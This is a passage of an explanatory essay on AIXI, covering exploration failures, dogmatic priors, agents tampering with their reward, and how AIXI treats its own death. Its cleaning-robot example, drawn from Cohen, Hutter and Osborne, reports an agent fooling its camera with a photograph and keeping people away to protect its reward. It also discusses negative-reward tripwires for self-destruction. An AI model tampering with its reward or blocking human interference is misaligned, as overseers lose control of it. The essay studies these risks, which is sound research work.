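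AIXI is therefore optimal in one of its candidates, so by definition it has no policy mismatch relative to this class. The mixture corresponds to candidate M in the signpost example, where someone tossed a coin to place the reward. But if we take the deterministic programs as the candidates, the mismatch remains, because each program fixes where the reward is.

Adding M to the list leaves the traveller's best policy and its value of 9 unchanged, but it lowers the value of perfect information, because an agent told that M is true would still have to find out how the coin landed. If M has weight 0.2 and L and R have 0.4 each, an agent told the true candidate would expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, so the value of perfect information is 0.8 instead of 1.

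The mixture, however, is only a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities for the possible next observations can sum to less than 1. This happens because some programs stop, or run forever without producing any more output. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI is therefore optimal for a semimeasure in the class but not for a true probability measure. If the class contained only candidates whose probabilities always sum to 1, it would exclude the mixture, and AIXI could again be optimal in none of them.

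A theorem about optimal behaviour covers AIXI, despite AIXI's uncertainty about its environment, if the theorem applies to every lower-semicomputable environment, but not if it applies only to deterministic worlds or to worlds whose probabilities sum to 1.

### How AIXI can stop exploring too soon

Hutter originally expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. This expectation is the main claim of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, but the same work shows that no agent can approach the best possible average reward in every environment. Suppose that in one world, pressing the left button first gives a reward of 1 forever and pressing the right one first gives 0 forever, while in another world the buttons are reversed. Whichever button an agent presses first, it gets 0 forever in one of these worlds.

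Orseau's 2010 paper *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* showed that AIXI can also fail to meet the weaker standard of eventually acting as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. It extended this result to any fixed prior.

A simple example shows how this can happen. A blue button always pays 0.5. A red button either never pays or starts to pay 1 at every press from some unknown step onwards. Each reward counts for 5% less than the one before. If the red button has started to pay, switching to it gains 0.5 a step, or 10 in total after discounting. If it hasn't, pressing it loses 0.5. AIXI should therefore press it only if the probability p that it has started satisfies

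10p > 0.5 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 0.048. There are infinitely many possible starting dates, but their weights sum to at most 1, so the total weight of the dates still to come shrinks towards zero. The weight on "never" stays fixed. At some point, p can no longer reach 0.048 and AIXI stops pressing the red button for good.

Suppose AIXI last presses the red button at step 900. In the world where the button starts giving a reward of 1 at step 901, AIXI's observations are the same as if the button never gave a reward, so it gets 0.5 a step forever when it could get 1. An agent that pressed the red button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would find the reward at step 1,024. If the button never gave a reward, those presses would reduce the agent's total reward by only 5 over the first 1,000 steps, and the average loss per step would keep falling.

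Like Rothschild's sellers, AIXI makes no mistake in its reasoning. It stops exploring because it discounts the future, while the other agent is better only by a standard based on the average over an unlimited future. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more and meets this standard in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap where the rewards are terrible but the best remaining policy is easy to find.

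### Priors that hold AIXI to a bad policy

AIXI can also fail to explore from the start. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". They take any computable policy, such as "always press blue", and give a large weight to a world where deviating from it even once means a reward of 0 forever. While the agent follows the policy, this world behaves just like the ordinary mixture. The ordinary mixture gets a smaller share of the weight, so every candidate world still has some.

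Suppose an agent's total discounted reward is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threatening world and the ordinary mixture have weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1. Rescaled so that the weights sum to 1, the threatening world has weight 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909. If the agent deviates, it gets 0 in that world and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so deviating is worth at most 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1. It never finds out whether the threat is real, because while it obeys, it would see the same observations either way.

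For example, an agent might get a reward for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence. AIXI can get stuck with a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, although tossing a coin would get half right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because the risk of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

Obeying is optimal in the threatening world, so there is no mismatch here. A dogmatic AIXI never explores because it very closely follows the policy that is optimal in a single candidate. In the signpost example, the mismatch showed that the traveller took the other candidate seriously enough to give something up for information about it.

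Leike and Hutter also describe a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between actions. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, they can choose a reference machine whose programs all begin with one random bit for each step. These bits determine which of the agent's actions the machine reverses before the world responds. Every pattern of reversals has the same weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward and every policy is optimal.

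These priors look contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. We could allow only machines that can simulate an ordinary reference machine with a short extra program. The dogmatic machine in the example would still qualify, since it needs at most 4 extra bits. Also requiring that the ordinary machine can easily simulate the new one would exclude more machines, but we would first have to decide which machine counts as ordinary.

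These results reduce the significance of what Hutter had proved about AIXI. AIXI is still Pareto-optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto-optimal in this class. For any policy and any rival, the class contains a world that rewards the policy forever once the two act differently and gives the rival nothing, so no rival can do at least as well in every world. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, but only if the test uses the same reference machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of reference machine.

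In MDPs where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, however, a Bayes-optimal agent that looks further and further ahead eventually acts optimally. Even in the general case, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn how much better another policy would have been.

### Experimenting on the reward

An agent that does explore can cause a different problem. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn what its reward depends on. If people send it a large reward when they are satisfied with the state of the world, it may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, and an agent that believes this has a reason to interfere with how its reward arrives.

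Suppose a cleaning robot has 100 days left and gets a reward of 1 on each day that a camera shows a clean room. It succeeds on 80% of days. The robot considers two candidate models. In one, the reward depends on the room, and in the other it depends on the camera's picture. Both models have made the same predictions so far, but the robot can tell them apart by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera for a day instead of cleaning.

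| Policy | Reward depends on the room | Reward depends on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clean every day | 80 | 80 |
| Try the photograph, then clean if it fails | 79.2 | 100 |

If w is the weight on "picture", the test is worthwhile when 20w > 0.8 × (1 − w), or when w is above about 0.038. For an agent like AIXI, with one program for each candidate, this holds if the "picture" program is no more than 4 bits longer than the other. With 1,000 days left, w would only have to be above 0.004.

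The test is optimal if the reward depends on the picture, so there is no mismatch, as with the original pump. There would be a mismatch if the robot could learn the answer by reading the camera's wiring diagram, at a loss of 0.4. Reading the diagram would then be the best policy on average when w is between 0.02 and 0.5, but optimal in neither candidate model.

The argument assumes that the agent can think of both candidates, does not start with a strong bias against the one about the picture, recognises what the information is worth and acts accordingly, and loses little by running the test. These assumptions give the agent only a reason to experiment. To conclude that it will take lasting control of its reward, we must also assume that it has a wide enough range of actions to do so and can overcome people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game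 The System?* covers these last two assumptions in its summary of the paper. It notes that the first fails for simple systems with restricted actions, and presents the second as the claim that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

If all of this holds, then once the photograph works, the robot's reward depends on the photograph staying in place, which gives the robot a reason to keep people away from the camera. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers behind the paper write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

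Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem but have concerns about each. One is to make the agent short-sighted. If the robot cared only about today's reward, it would try the photograph only if w was above 0.8. Another is to make the agent risk-averse. Under the worst-case rule, it would never try the photograph, because it could end up with 79.2 instead of 80. They also consider agents that imitate people, and agents that infer what people want from their behaviour, as in the off-switch game.

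*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites this argument as a reason to change what AIXI maximises. In its version, the designer can choose a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, with no reward signal. The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make almost no difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if only the first press of a button counts, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always better. The change removes the reward signal that the robot tampered with, but the designer still has to specify the right utility function.

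### How AIXI treats its own death

AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can sum to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions. They prove that the agent behaves as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever, even though nobody has specified that value.

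Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it does, because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action has a positive value. They also prove that if rewards are always negative, the agent takes such a fatal action whenever one is available.

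The theorems don't apply directly to AIXI. We could treat the mixture as the known environment, since it belongs to the class, but under the mixture no action is ever certain to be fatal, because some program always continues. The reward range still affects how AIXI weighs a risk of death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before it pays. The rewards at successive steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth

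2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3. The agent now takes the risk, because death ends its losses.

AIXI's beliefs about death also change as it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one is safe and the other kills it with probability 0.1 at every step. After 20 steps, the weight on the dangerous world is 0.9²⁰ ÷ (0.9²⁰ + 1) = 0.108, and after 50 steps it is about 0.005. This is correct updating, but if the world is dangerous, the risk at the next step is still 10%. The only observation that could have corrected AIXI's belief is its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk on the path it follows approaches zero, however dangerous the world is. It may still believe that other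 actions would kill it, because if it never jumps off a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence that it would survive the fall.

They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it became a threat. They acknowledge that an agent that tries to destroy itself is also a safety risk. Such an agent also wouldn't meet Thornley's standard for shutdown, which requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the button press.

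The tripwire depends on treating the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They examine a pessimistic rule that assigns it to the worst possible continuation. The table shows their example under both interpretations, assuming the lowest possible reward is 1 less than the reward for playing safe.

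| Possible rewards | Always safe | Always risky, if missing probability means death | Always risky, if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −3, −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −2.33 |

The two interpretations agree when the lowest reward is 0. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the agent that expects death takes the risk. The pessimistic agent still plays safe because it expects −3 at every step after the observations stop, so negative rewards would not work as a tripwire for it. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that one could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.
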